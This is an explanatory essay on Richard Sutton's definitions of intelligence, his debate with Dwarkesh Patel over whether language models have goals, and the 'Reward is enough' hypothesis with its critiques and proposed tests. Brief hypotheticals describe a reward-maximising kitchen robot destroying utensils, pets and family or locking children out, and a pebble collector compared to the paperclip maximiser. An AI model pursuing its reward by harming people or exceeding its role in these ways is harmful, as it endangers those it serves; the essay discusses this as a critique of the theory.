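Sutton had reservations about Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program. In 2001 he noted that it could not search to the end of a game, so it had to judge the positions it reached with a scoring function that people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function, which he considered a major strength.

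### From "computational" to "domain-independent"

In a talk at Stanford in March 2023, Sutton (2023) changed a word in McCarthy's definition, calling intelligence "the domain-independent part of the ability to achieve goals". He also rejected the view that intelligence is the ability to mimic people. He noted that some of the points in his list, which included both of these, were definitions rather than claims.

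The new wording excludes much that McCarthy's includes. Many chess programs contain a stored list of good opening moves. A program that uses the list is computing, but the list is useless in any other game, whereas a general method of search or learning can be used in many. Block's table of conversations would also count as much less intelligent, because only its small matching routine would be useful elsewhere.

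Under Sutton's 2023 definition, knowledge no longer counts towards intelligence. A doctor who has learned to recognise a thousand diseases can achieve goals she couldn't as a student, because of what her brain now computes. That makes her more intelligent by McCarthy's definition, but not by Sutton's unless her training also made her better at learning or reasoning in general. It is also hard to say how general a method must be to count as domain-independent, since a route planner that works in every city still can't play chess. Perhaps for these reasons, Sutton did not keep the new wording, and in 2025 he was again quoting "the computational part".

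Of the talk's ideas, the picture of the agent survived. A year earlier, Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, had proposed a model of the agent that included a goal and that several disciplines could share. The 2023 version has four learned components. Perception summarizes the agent's situation, a policy chooses actions, a value function estimates future reward, and a transition model predicts the results of actions.

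The value function lets a distant goal guide behaviour now. When a chess player captures a piece, the estimated chance of winning goes up, and that rise reinforces the capture immediately, before the game is over. Sutton thinks the same process keeps someone working for ten years on a company that may pay off only at the end.

### Whether language models have goals

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, asked Sutton what large language models were missing. Sutton replied that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that a system without one is merely "a behaving system". Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written, and Patel suggested that this is a goal. "That's not a goal," Sutton answered. "It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect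 which tokens come next in the text.

That is true of the first stage of training, in which the text is already fixed. It isn't true of a model in use, whose replies affect what the other person types next. Sutton had a different argument for that case. He held that the model has a target in training but not in conversation, because nothing in an ordinary conversation shows whether its reply was right. He concluded that there is no right reply, and so no truth for the model's earlier training to approximate. For a reinforcement learner, by contrast, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.

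Patel answered the first half by describing early training as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses a token and is scored on how far off it was. This fits the reward hypothesis better than Sutton allowed. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but she can still have the goal of forecasting it well, and she could be rewarded for each accurate forecast. To exclude goals like hers, Sutton would need a requirement that the reward hypothesis does not contain. McCarthy's definition has one in the phrase "in the world", which Sutton left out when he restated the definition in 2016 and again when he quoted it to Patel.

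Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether the models predict the consequences of their output. Patel pointed out that a model can give a sensible answer when asked how a user would respond. Sutton agreed, but said the model would not be surprised if the user did something else, and would not change as a result. Patel replied that models working on a mathematics problem often notice that an approach is failing and try another. Sutton did not accept this as a prediction about the world. By "change" he seems to have meant a lasting adjustment to the model's knowledge, which a model does not need in order to revise its answer within one conversation.

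His own test from 2016 gives him only limited support. Few users can predict a language model's behavior from its mechanism, which involves billions of numbers. Someone who asks for help with a letter will usually predict its behavior well by assuming that it is trying to write a good one. For that user, the model has a goal in the 2016 sense, just as the chess computer does for the weak player. Sutton could reply that the user would predict better still by thinking of the model as imitating what a person would write. But which description predicts better would then have to be tested case by case, and the answer may change when developers train the model further.

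Patel raised this further training himself. He noted that a language model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton conceded that in mathematics such models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that training in some way gives them that goal. But he distinguished mathematics, which he compared to standard planning, from the physical world, whose workings an agent has to learn from what happens.

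The concession makes it hard to maintain that a goal must involve changing the physical world, since finding a proof does not. McCarthy and Hayes had already allowed for an "intellectual world" of mathematics. Sutton's comments in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, suggest how he might apply the same idea. Each step in a proof takes the prover from one state to another, and Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, determines the new state. The prover's actions therefore have consequences, and the prover has a definite outcome to aim at. If that is enough for a goal, a language model can have one. The remaining dispute is over how well such a model can learn the consequences of its actions where nobody has written down the rules.

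### Imitation and the frozen model

Sutton also objected to starting from human examples at all. Patel argued that imitation could give a model a reasonable starting point for learning from experience, as it does for children. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on hunting seals in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, which is why each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but considered such copying a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

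The same dispute came up in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, after Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. One interviewer, Sonya Huang, said she had acquired her knowledge at school by supervised learning, that is, from examples of right answers. Sutton answered that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Language models do differ from children in this way, because their output is the word itself, but this doesn't show that a system that starts by copying words can't later use them to pursue goals. Another interviewer, Alfred Lin, later said school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge far faster than experience could have. Javed agreed, and said an agent's own experience should include learning about human culture.

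By then, Sutton's main complaint was that language models stop learning when people start using them, because their internal numbers, or weights, no longer change. The interviewers mentioned models from the coding company Cursor that do keep updating. Javed accepted them as examples of continual learning, but thought it inefficient to pool data from thousands of users when one person wants to teach a model something specific. He didn't object to any amount of pretraining, as long as learning continued afterwards. Sutton, too, said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though he thought people attached to prior knowledge had tended to neglect learning. He called language models an amazing breakthrough and estimated that fluent language makes up a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

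A frozen model can still be intelligent by McCarthy's definition, but Sutton and Javed argue that it will achieve fewer goals. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, and no prior training can cover the particular people and circumstances an agent will meet. An assistant that could not learn its employer's habits would keep making the same mistakes.

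Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player, the reward is winning; for a squirrel, it may have to do with nuts; and for animals in general, it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also reward the agent for improving its understanding of the environment.

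## The 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Silver and colleagues argue that even if an agent's reward is arbitrary, as Sutton holds, agents with very different rewards would need many of the same abilities. A squirrel rewarded for nuts and a robot rewarded for clean plates would both need to see, remember, plan and deal with others.

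Researchers have usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues propose that one general goal could produce all of these abilities.

### The argument and its two main examples

Their central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rich environment, such as the natural world, demands many abilities of anything that succeeds in it.
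2. An agent that maximises reward succeeds, because reward is the measure of success.
3. Therefore, an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment must have those abilities.

To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places and remember them. It also has to bluff about where the nuts are so that other squirrels don't steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence therefore all serve one goal. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones and remember where they are. Silver and colleagues say it would also need language, to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence, to encourage children to make less of it.

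"Reward is enough" argues that reward maximization explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, whereas a program that sorts pictures of the two has the skill without that reason. A single goal also removes the problem of combining separately designed abilities, since the agent develops its abilities to work together.

In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson complained to Sutton that the paper didn't explain how agents build internal models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was only about the problem. He said an agent needs a model to get reward, so specifying the reward is enough to drive the agent to build one.

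### Seven abilities

Silver and colleagues apply the argument to seven abilities. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion, but an agent also has to learn, because it can't store all the knowledge it might need in every possible life. Perception helps an agent get reward in ways that labelling tasks don't capture, since the harm from mistaking a crocodile for something else depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming. Social intelligence means predicting and influencing other agents, whom Silver and colleagues treat as part of the environment, and it includes exploiting their mistakes. Generalisation means using past experience in new circumstances within a single life, as a fruit-eating animal does when it comes to an unfamiliar tree. Imitation includes working out how another's body corresponds to one's own, as a baby watching its mother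 has to do, and learning which examples to avoid.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that by 2021 researchers had made great progress on language by training models to predict text, but they doubt that prediction alone covers everything people do with language. People talk while looking, pointing and acting, for example when two of them are carrying an awkward object. They also talk to get results: a salesperson adjusts her words to increase sales, and a politician to win votes. What is worth saying depends on the speaker's situation. A miner needs to discuss the stability of rocks and a farmer the fertility of soil, but discussing farming takes time away from doing it. A new disease or a rival's new grievance may also call for language that no existing collection of text contains.

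"Reward is enough" instead treats a sentence as an action. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" may get a dog to bring it something. If an agent can eat only with other people's help, it may have to follow directions to food, explain how to grow it, bargain for a share, and build relationships that make the next bargain easier.

These examples show why an agent would benefit from learning a language that others already speak, but not how a language would begin among agents that have none. *Scalar reward is not enough* opposes the hypothesis but accepts that reward could lead agents to develop a language, because reward-maximising agents have invented signals that they combine into larger messages. It doubts that a single number can explain the full complexity of human language. Someone trying to persuade a friend, for example, also wants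 to keep the friend's trust. But a single long-run reward can account for both aims. A salesperson who lies may gain one sale today and lose the customer's next ten, so she has a reason to be honest even if she cares only about sales. The objection needs a case in which the speaker values trust apart from anything it later brings.

General intelligence is the most ambitious of the seven. Silver and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Legg and Hutter measure it across many environments, each with its own reward. Silver and colleagues think one reward in one complex environment could produce it, because the agent would have to achieve many subgoals. For example, an animal's overall reward may be as simple as avoiding hunger, but the animal has to forage, fight and flee at different times. Silver and colleagues expect that an artificial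 agent whose only goal is to preserve its battery or to survive would also develop general intelligence, if its experience is varied enough.

However, achieving the subgoals that serve one reward is different from achieving any goal that someone might set. A squirrel achieves many subgoals, but it can't take on an arbitrary goal such as sorting laundry. *Scalar reward is not enough* similarly objects that an agent that has only observed one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly.

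Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that a single reward seems, on the surface, unsuited to a general-purpose AI that people can direct to any task. They suggest a reward function that changes with the user's request. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. They add that users' feedback could serve as the single overall reward. That would fit the 2021 hypothesis, but the agent's generality would then come largely from the variety of things people ask for.

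### Collecting pebbles

Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence "may be quite robust" to the choice of reward, so general intelligence may not require a carefully chosen one. Whether a squirrel maximised survival time, maximised offspring or minimised pain, it would still have to see, move and handle things.

*Reward is enough* gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. It may begin by learning to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help and use vehicles. Eventually it may quarry rock to make new pebbles, invent machinery or build a company. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique of the hypothesis, notes the similarity to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that uses great intelligence to pursue the trivial goal of making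 paperclips.

An agent can always collect more pebbles, but many rewards have a maximum. A pet squirrel whose bowl is always full can keep its hunger at zero without hiding any nuts. A robot rewarded for a full battery can sit on its charger, and it needs further abilities only if something threatens the power supply. The robustness claim is therefore most plausible for rewards that have no maximum or are hard to keep at their maximum.

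It also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a pebble collector can either gather 100 pebbles a day by hand forever, or spend ten years building a company while collecting nothing and then get a million pebbles a day. With a discount of 0.999 per day, gathering by hand has a return of 100,000 and the company has a return of about 26 million. With a discount of 0.99, gathering by hand has a return of 10,000 and the company is worth far less than one pebble. The reward for each pebble is the same, but only the more patient agent has any use for the skills of running a company.

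### Prediction, imitation and recorded data

Silver and colleagues also consider what else might be enough for intelligence. Finding patterns in observations and predicting future ones can help an agent understand its experience, but neither is enough for it to choose what to do. Even with a perfect forecast of rain, the agent would still have to decide whether to take an umbrella. Silver and colleagues also reject the minimisation of free energy, a theory from neuroscience, because they think it can't be directed towards a wide range of goals.

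Supervised learning from human examples gives an agent actions to copy, but "Reward is enough" argues that such an agent may be limited to what people already do, when it might need to pursue goals that people don't have in places where people don't live. The paper makes a similar objection to learning offline, from a fixed set of records. For example, a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act for itself can test its mistaken beliefs and try things that nobody has recorded.

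The case against prediction shows that prediction needs a supplement, but the supplement could be small. A short program could use a good enough predictor to forecast the result of each available action, then choose the action with the best result. Most of the system's knowledge would come from prediction, and it would use reward only to choose among the forecasts.

Silver and colleagues hold imitation to a higher standard than reward. They count a squirrel as a success for reward, although a squirrel will never build a nut harvester either. A machine with every human ability and no others would be intelligent by any ordinary standard. They allow that one might imagine all those abilities emerging from enough human data, but they dispute whether imitation could go further.

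By 2025 this had become the main point. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently, and that language models are more general than earlier reinforcement learning agents. But they argue that data about what people already know can't capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs.

In remarks that The Decoder reported in 2026, Sutton made an exception for systems that evaluate what they generate. A computer can, for example, check a step in a proof or run code to see whether it works. He credits such systems with "true creativity and true discovery". But a program can evaluate its output without learning from reward. It could write a thousand proofs, keep the one that passes the check and learn nothing from the rest. That would fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which covers any way of maximising reward, but would not support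 the learning conjecture.

### Abilities that help and abilities that are necessary

The argument requires an ability to be necessary for maximising reward in an environment, which is easy to confuse with being helpful. Suppose bluffing saves a squirrel 3 nuts in every 100. A squirrel must bluff to get the maximum reward, but one that never bluffs still gets 97% of it. Silver and colleagues write that behaviour which maximises reward "must necessarily exhibit" the relevant abilities. That may be true of a perfect maximiser, but elsewhere they refer only to a good agent that performs well, and such an agent can lack many useful abilities.

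There may also be several ways to get the same reward. The kitchen robot could learn to reason with children, or it could lock the kitchen door. If locking the door works, the robot can keep the kitchen clean without conversation. Showing that a reward requires a particular ability would mean ruling out simpler alternatives, which the paper doesn't try to do for any of its examples. Silver and Sutton write more cautiously that a simple goal in a complex environment "may often require" many skills.

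Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a certain kind of success requires one important ability. The ability is knowledge of how the environment works, in the form of a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ subgoals to achieve in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then work out every probability $P$ in the environment with an error of at most

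$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals in a row gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent half as likely to succeed as the best possible one gives the same bound if it can handle 101 subgoals in a row.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and a robot has to choose between making it open more than 29 times in 100 pushes and making it open 29 times or fewer. If the robot chooses the higher range here but the lower one when the dividing line is 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. The robot's choices contain that information even if nobody programmed it to make predictions.

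Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. A second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities, so the requirement comes from planning over several steps.

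This is good support for the idea that success requires abilities, but it assumes an agent that can achieve many goals, whereas Silver and colleagues start from one reward. It applies to their case only if that reward forces the agent to become good at many long tasks, which they assert but do not prove. The gap may be fairly small, since the proof requires only about as many goals as the longest goal has subgoals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Neither theorem shows that an agent needs language or social intelligence, or that it uses its world model to plan.

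### Agents with limited abilities

Real agents, such as squirrels, have limited memory and time, so they get less reward than ideal agents would. "Maximising reward" might therefore mean doing as well as those limits allow. But the best agent within those limits may still lack an ability that would have brought more reward. Suppose a pebble-collecting robot has enough memory for only two skills. Finding beaches adds 50 pebbles a day, sorting stones adds 30 and persuading people to help adds 20. The best possible robot with that memory finds beaches and sorts stones, but can't persuade anybody. A richer environment can make this problem worse by adding more skills that compete for the same memory.

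Limited memory does support the argument about learning. An agent with unlimited memory could be born knowing how to live in both the Arctic and Africa, but a real agent's memory is limited, so it has to find out where it is and learn what it needs there.

A limited agent may also fail to find the best behaviour within its reach. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a hypothetical bird whose brain is designed to reward it more the better its song sounds. The bird also has to decide how to divide its time between singing and foraging. A young bird sings badly, so it gets little reward for practising and might forage instead, even though practice would help it most at that age. It would keep practising if it could foresee how well it would eventually sing, but it might give up if it goes by the rewards it has had so far.

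Richens and colleagues also infer from their theorem that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. They conclude that where learning such a model isn't feasible, no one can guarantee that the agent will succeed.

### What makes an environment rich

*What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) states the hypothesis only for "sufficiently complex" environments. Much depends on that condition, but Silver and colleagues never say exactly what it means. They also decline to say which environment would produce the most intelligence, because they expect different environments to produce different kinds. According to the McGill slides, which are a little more specific, the natural world is rich enough, some simulated worlds might be, and most of the environments that reinforcement learning researchers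 use are not.

The size of the environment can't be all that matters. A room whose walls flicker with random patterns has a huge number of possible states, but a robot vacuum cleaner can ignore all of them. Weather, predators and rivals aren't enough either. An oak and a squirrel live in the same wood, but the oak has few ways to act on anything it might learn. Silver and colleagues could say that the oak's environment is poorer, because they count the body as part of the environment.

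An environment is rich, then, if better perception, memory or planning would bring the agent more reward through the actions open to it. By that definition, a rich environment is one that rewards intelligence, so the first premise may be true by definition. The claim about squirrels is still testable, because researchers could find out whether squirrels with poor memories go hungry.

### From Go to the natural world

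Even if maximising reward requires these abilities, an agent might need an unrealistic amount of experience to learn them, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee against this. In response to the worry that reward, a single number, carries too little information, they point out that an agent can also learn by predicting its observations, estimating its future reward and watching others. The pebble collector would depend on these other ways of learning during the ten years it spent building a company, when it would get no reward.

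The main example of successful learning in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them, whereas AlphaZero developed all these skills by pursuing the single goal of winning. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but only within a board game, where the rules never change and a computer can play against itself as many times as the computing budget allows. Silver and colleagues themselves call Go a simple environment.

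Silver and Sutton later wrote that agents of this type had not moved from simulations, which have a precisely defined reward, to open-ended reality, which has many rewards, most of them seemingly ill defined. They expect agents to do so by learning continually from long streams of real-world experience. Silver left DeepMind and is now pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*.

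## Whether the hypothesis is true by definition

One objection to the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that it can't be false, because every behaviour maximises some reward. The premise is correct and takes a few lines to prove. The objection succeeds only if Silver and colleagues claimed nothing more than this premise.

### A reward for every policy

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives one action for each situation. Define a reward that pays 1 when the agent takes the action that $\pi$ gives, and 0 otherwise:

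$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No agent can earn more than 1 at any step, and an agent that follows $\pi$ earns 1 at every step. No policy can have a higher return, so $\pi$ is optimal for this reward. If the policy depends on the agent's history, the reward can depend on that history too, and the proof is the same.

An agent that departs from $\pi$ does worse. With a discount of 0.9, following $\pi$ forever has a return of 10, and a single departure at the third step lowers it to 9.19. The exception is a departure in a situation that never comes up. In their 2021 paper on Markov reward, Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent can't reach, so no reward can make one better than the other from the starting state.

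Suppose a robot can distinguish 20 situations and has 4 possible actions in each. It has 4<sup>20</sup> deterministic policies, or about 1.1 trillion. One might clean the floor well, and another might drive the robot into a wall until its battery dies. For any of these policies, we can define a reward that it maximises, so saying that the robot's behaviour maximises a reward rules out none of them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the same construction for a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does.

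This doesn't prove that reward can express every goal. A goal can be more than a single policy, and some goals of this kind can't be captured by any Markov reward.

### The charge of circularity

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat accuses Silver and colleagues of arguing in a circle. He says they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a candidate for a medical degree says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Roitblat writes that one could similarly define wealth as having a lot of money and then explain why people accumulate money by their goal of being wealthy.

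In his AIhub conversation with Hanson, Sutton said that anyone with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which seems to support the charge. Like the similar argument from Bowling and colleagues, his claim holds only for an agent that can maximise any reward. No definition implies that an agent rewarded only for food needs memory or language to get it.

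Roitblat compares the hypothesis to saying that people become wealthy by accumulating money, which is true by definition. But the claim that no merchant in medieval Venice could become wealthy without learning to read could be false, because a historian might find one who did. Silver and colleagues make these two kinds of claim easy to confuse because they use "intelligence" both for the ability to achieve goals and for a list of abilities such as perception and language, and the hypothesis could be false only if it is about the list.

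Roitblat also gives reasons to think the hypothesis is false. He argues that reward can only select among actions an agent has available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly or navigate by sonar, however much those abilities would help it. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of Go, a way of searching through moves, and an output limited to legal moves, so it never had to learn to rule out other actions, such as throwing the board on the floor.

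A claim can't be both empty and false, so these must be objections to the idea that reward is the only ingredient an agent needs, rather than to the circular argument. Sutton rejected that idea when he told Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". He was drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery. Sutton thinks reward belongs to the first level, and that AI researchers have neglected this level while arguing about whether to use neural networks or symbols.

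The mouse is not a counterexample to the main hypothesis, because its body counts as part of its environment and doesn't allow it to fly. The example is a bigger problem for the learning conjecture, since a learner that never tries a useful action can't discover that the action brings reward.

Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan, objects in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. If the designers add rules against this to the reward, he argues, then some of the intelligence comes from them. The example is a stronger reason not to build such a robot than to deny that it would be intelligent, since killing a whole family would probably take a good deal of perception and planning.

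### Rewards that people add afterwards

More seriously, a defender of the hypothesis can invent a reward after seeing the behaviour. Roitblat recalls the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who tried to explain language by reinforcement. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting was present when the person earned a reward for that word. But the person could have said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner would need to assume a different feature for each.

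Sutton answered the comparison with behaviourism by pointing out that behaviourists refused to discuss what goes on inside the mind, whereas reinforcement learning researchers study little else. That is a fair answer to a different complaint from Chomsky's, which was that nobody had identified the reward for saying "Dutch" independently of the remark it was supposed to explain. A researcher can make that mistake with any theory of what goes on inside the mind.

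Hanson gave Sutton an example where this matters. Experimenters trained animals to press a lever for food and then put a bowl of free food in the same box. If food were the only reward and pressing took effort, the animals should have gone to the bowl. Instead, they mostly ignored it and went on pressing. When the experimenters locked the lever, the animals ate some of the free food but kept going back to check the lever.

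Sutton replied that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include understanding the world as well as food and drink. He may be right, but we can test this only if the new reward predicts something besides what it was added to explain. If animals press levers in order to understand them, for example, they should lose interest in a lever that always does the same thing and prefer one they haven't worked out yet, and an experiment could show that they don't.

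He treats conflicts between goals in the same way. Sutton thinks someone who wants both an expensive car and a nice house has only one goal, getting reward, and is choosing between strategies for it. On this description, no choice the person makes could show that they have two goals. Sutton calls the idea that reward is a single number his "null hypothesis" and means to keep it for as long as he can.

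### What the authors claim beyond this

Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They conceded that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, and limited their claim to abilities that nobody chose the reward to produce. Rewarding an agent for food and seeing whether it learns grammar would therefore test the hypothesis, but rewarding it for each grammatical sentence would not.

We can count how much this restriction excludes. A matching reward has to contain the robot's whole policy, which takes 2 bits for each of its 20 situations, or 40 bits in total. Whatever language we use to describe rewards, there are only about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Each describes at most one reward, and a reward can make at most one policy better than all the others. So fewer than one in a million of the robot's policies can be the single best policy for a reward that short.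 Every behaviour maximises some reward, but almost none is the best way to get a simple one, provided that we choose the language before we see the behaviour.

The reward must be simple, and it must also be one that nobody chose in order to produce the ability in question. A reward of "1 for each object that the agent names correctly" is simple, but someone would choose it in order to produce the ability to name objects.

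Sutton made a related distinction when Hanson suggested that a furnace might count as maximising reward. He said that a furnace's controller follows instructions and drives an error to zero, whereas an agent that maximises reward has to work out for itself what to do. A matching reward is much closer to the furnace's instructions, because it specifies the right action in every situation and the agent only has to find out what that action is.

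### Three readings and what would count against them

On the weakest reading, the hypothesis is that every intelligent behaviour fits some reward. No observation could count against this, so evidence that an animal's behaviour is consistent with maximising reward is weak unless the researchers specified the reward beforehand. Silver and colleagues cite evidence of this kind for perception in some animals.

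Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, run into the same difficulty. Martin notes in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that is the same in every state explains any policy, and that multiplying a reward by 5 does not change the best behaviour. Ng and Russell had already characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

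Even this reading has some content if we require the reward to stay the same when the circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that also have an incentive to keep their actions somewhat random. They show that observers can't identify such an agent's reward from its behaviour in one environment. But observers can recover it, up to a constant, if they see the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

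Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner turns left at the sofa and reaches its dock. This behaviour fits either a reward for turning left at the sofa or a reward for reaching the dock. If the owner moves the dock to the right, the two rewards predict different turns. Moving the dock is much the same as William James's test for purpose.

A stronger reading is that many simple rewards, in rich environments, *require* perception, memory, language and so on. This is the main claim of the 2021 paper, and it could be false. Researchers would have evidence against it if, for most of the simple rewards they tried, an agent got nearly all the available reward in such an environment without the ability in question. *Scalar reward is not enough* treats the hypothesis as a claim of this kind. It accepts the hypothesis for knowledge, learning and imitation but disputes it for several other abilities, which would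 make no sense if the hypothesis were true by definition.

But Silver and colleagues' wording makes the claim hard to refute. If abilities need to arise from only "one of many possible reward signals", then a hundred rewards that fail to produce language prove little, because the next one might succeed. They also suggest that intelligence is quite robust to the choice of reward, which is easier to refute. If an agent with no language could maximise 95 out of 100 rewards, language would not be robust in this sense.

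The third reading, the learning conjecture, is about what trained agents will actually acquire. Evidence against it would be a powerful learner that, after a great deal of experience in a rich environment, still lacks an ability that would bring it much more reward. But Silver and colleagues don't say how powerful the learner has to be or how much experience it needs, so defenders could always reply that it wasn't powerful enough. The conjecture can therefore be refuted only for a specified learner and amount of training. Researchers have trained enough agents to begin judging it this way.

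Glukhov makes a prediction that could test the hypothesis. A message can be protected from errors by sending it several times. A block code does this with far less extra data, by adding a short summary that the receiver uses to detect and repair mistakes. He thinks that an agent trained on a single reward could find the right number of repetitions but could never invent block codes. If he is right, the hypothesis is false for at least one kind of invention. His objection would be refuted if such an agent did invent them.

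### A fair test

A fair test would fix the reward, the environment and the predicted abilities before anyone trains an agent. For example, the environment could be a simulated wood with seasons, rivals and food that agents can hide. One team would write down 20 simple rewards, such as calories eaten, days survived or distance travelled, without knowing which ability the experiment tests. Another team would predict that successful agents will remember where they hid their food.

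The experimenters then train agents with and without a working memory. If the agents with memory earn 100 points a day, the reward requires memory in that wood if those without it earn 40, but not if they earn 97. Both teams should agree in advance on how low the score without memory has to be for a reward to count as requiring it, and on how many of the 20 rewards have to meet that test. If they settle on a score below 80 points and at least 15 rewards, and only 6 rewards meet the test, the prediction has failed.

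The experimenters also need to measure memory separately from reward, because an agent that hides all its food under one tree will find it every time without remembering any particular hiding place. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) points out that a system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test, so inferring the method from the success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The experimenters could guard against this by choosing the hiding places themselves and changing them between trials. Abel and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest that future work should examine whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

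If the prediction failed, defenders could still say that the wood wasn't rich enough. So the teams would also have to define richness beforehand, without mentioning the ability. They might require a certain number of species, or events that never repeat exactly.

By this standard, AlphaZero was a fairly good test. Its designers chose winning as the reward without reference to any particular skill. The rules of Go were thousands of years old, and earlier researchers had already named the separate abilities. Roitblat's complaint about built-in search does not invalidate the result, because the program played badly before training, with the same rules and search method. But the test covers only one reward and one simple kind of environment.

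### The same dispute in economics and biology

Economists have long argued about whether people maximise utility, a number that represents how much they want each outcome. Glukhov traces "reward is enough" back to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always pursues wealth efficiently. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, an early user of the idea, applied it only to behaviour that results from the pursuit of wealth.

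Within those limits, the idea makes predictions, and some of them fail. According to Glukhov, a typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and may lose slightly, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. Someone who cared only about money would therefore find another job. An economist can save the theory by adding a "calling" or "personal fulfilment" to the innovator's reward, but Glukhov objects that nobody can then say what innovators are maximising, or how they know they are maximising it.

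He goes too far when he argues that crime refutes the principle of a single reward because most criminals would earn more in other work. This shows that criminals don't maximise their lifetime income, but they might be maximising something else. Even if they aren't, some people's failure to maximise a reward doesn't tell us which abilities maximising it would take.

Economists can make the claim that people maximise utility testable by assuming that a person's tastes stay fixed while prices change. Say apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £12 on 2 apples and 5 pears. She could have bought 5 apples and 2 pears for £9 and had money left for more fruit, so she must prefer the basket with more pears. Then the prices swap, and she spends £12 on 5 apples and 2 pears, although her old basket now costs only £9. No fixed utility fits both choices if she always prefers more fruit to less.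 An economist who then explains her choices by a taste for expensive fruit is saving the theory in the same way as someone who picks a reward to match whatever an agent does.

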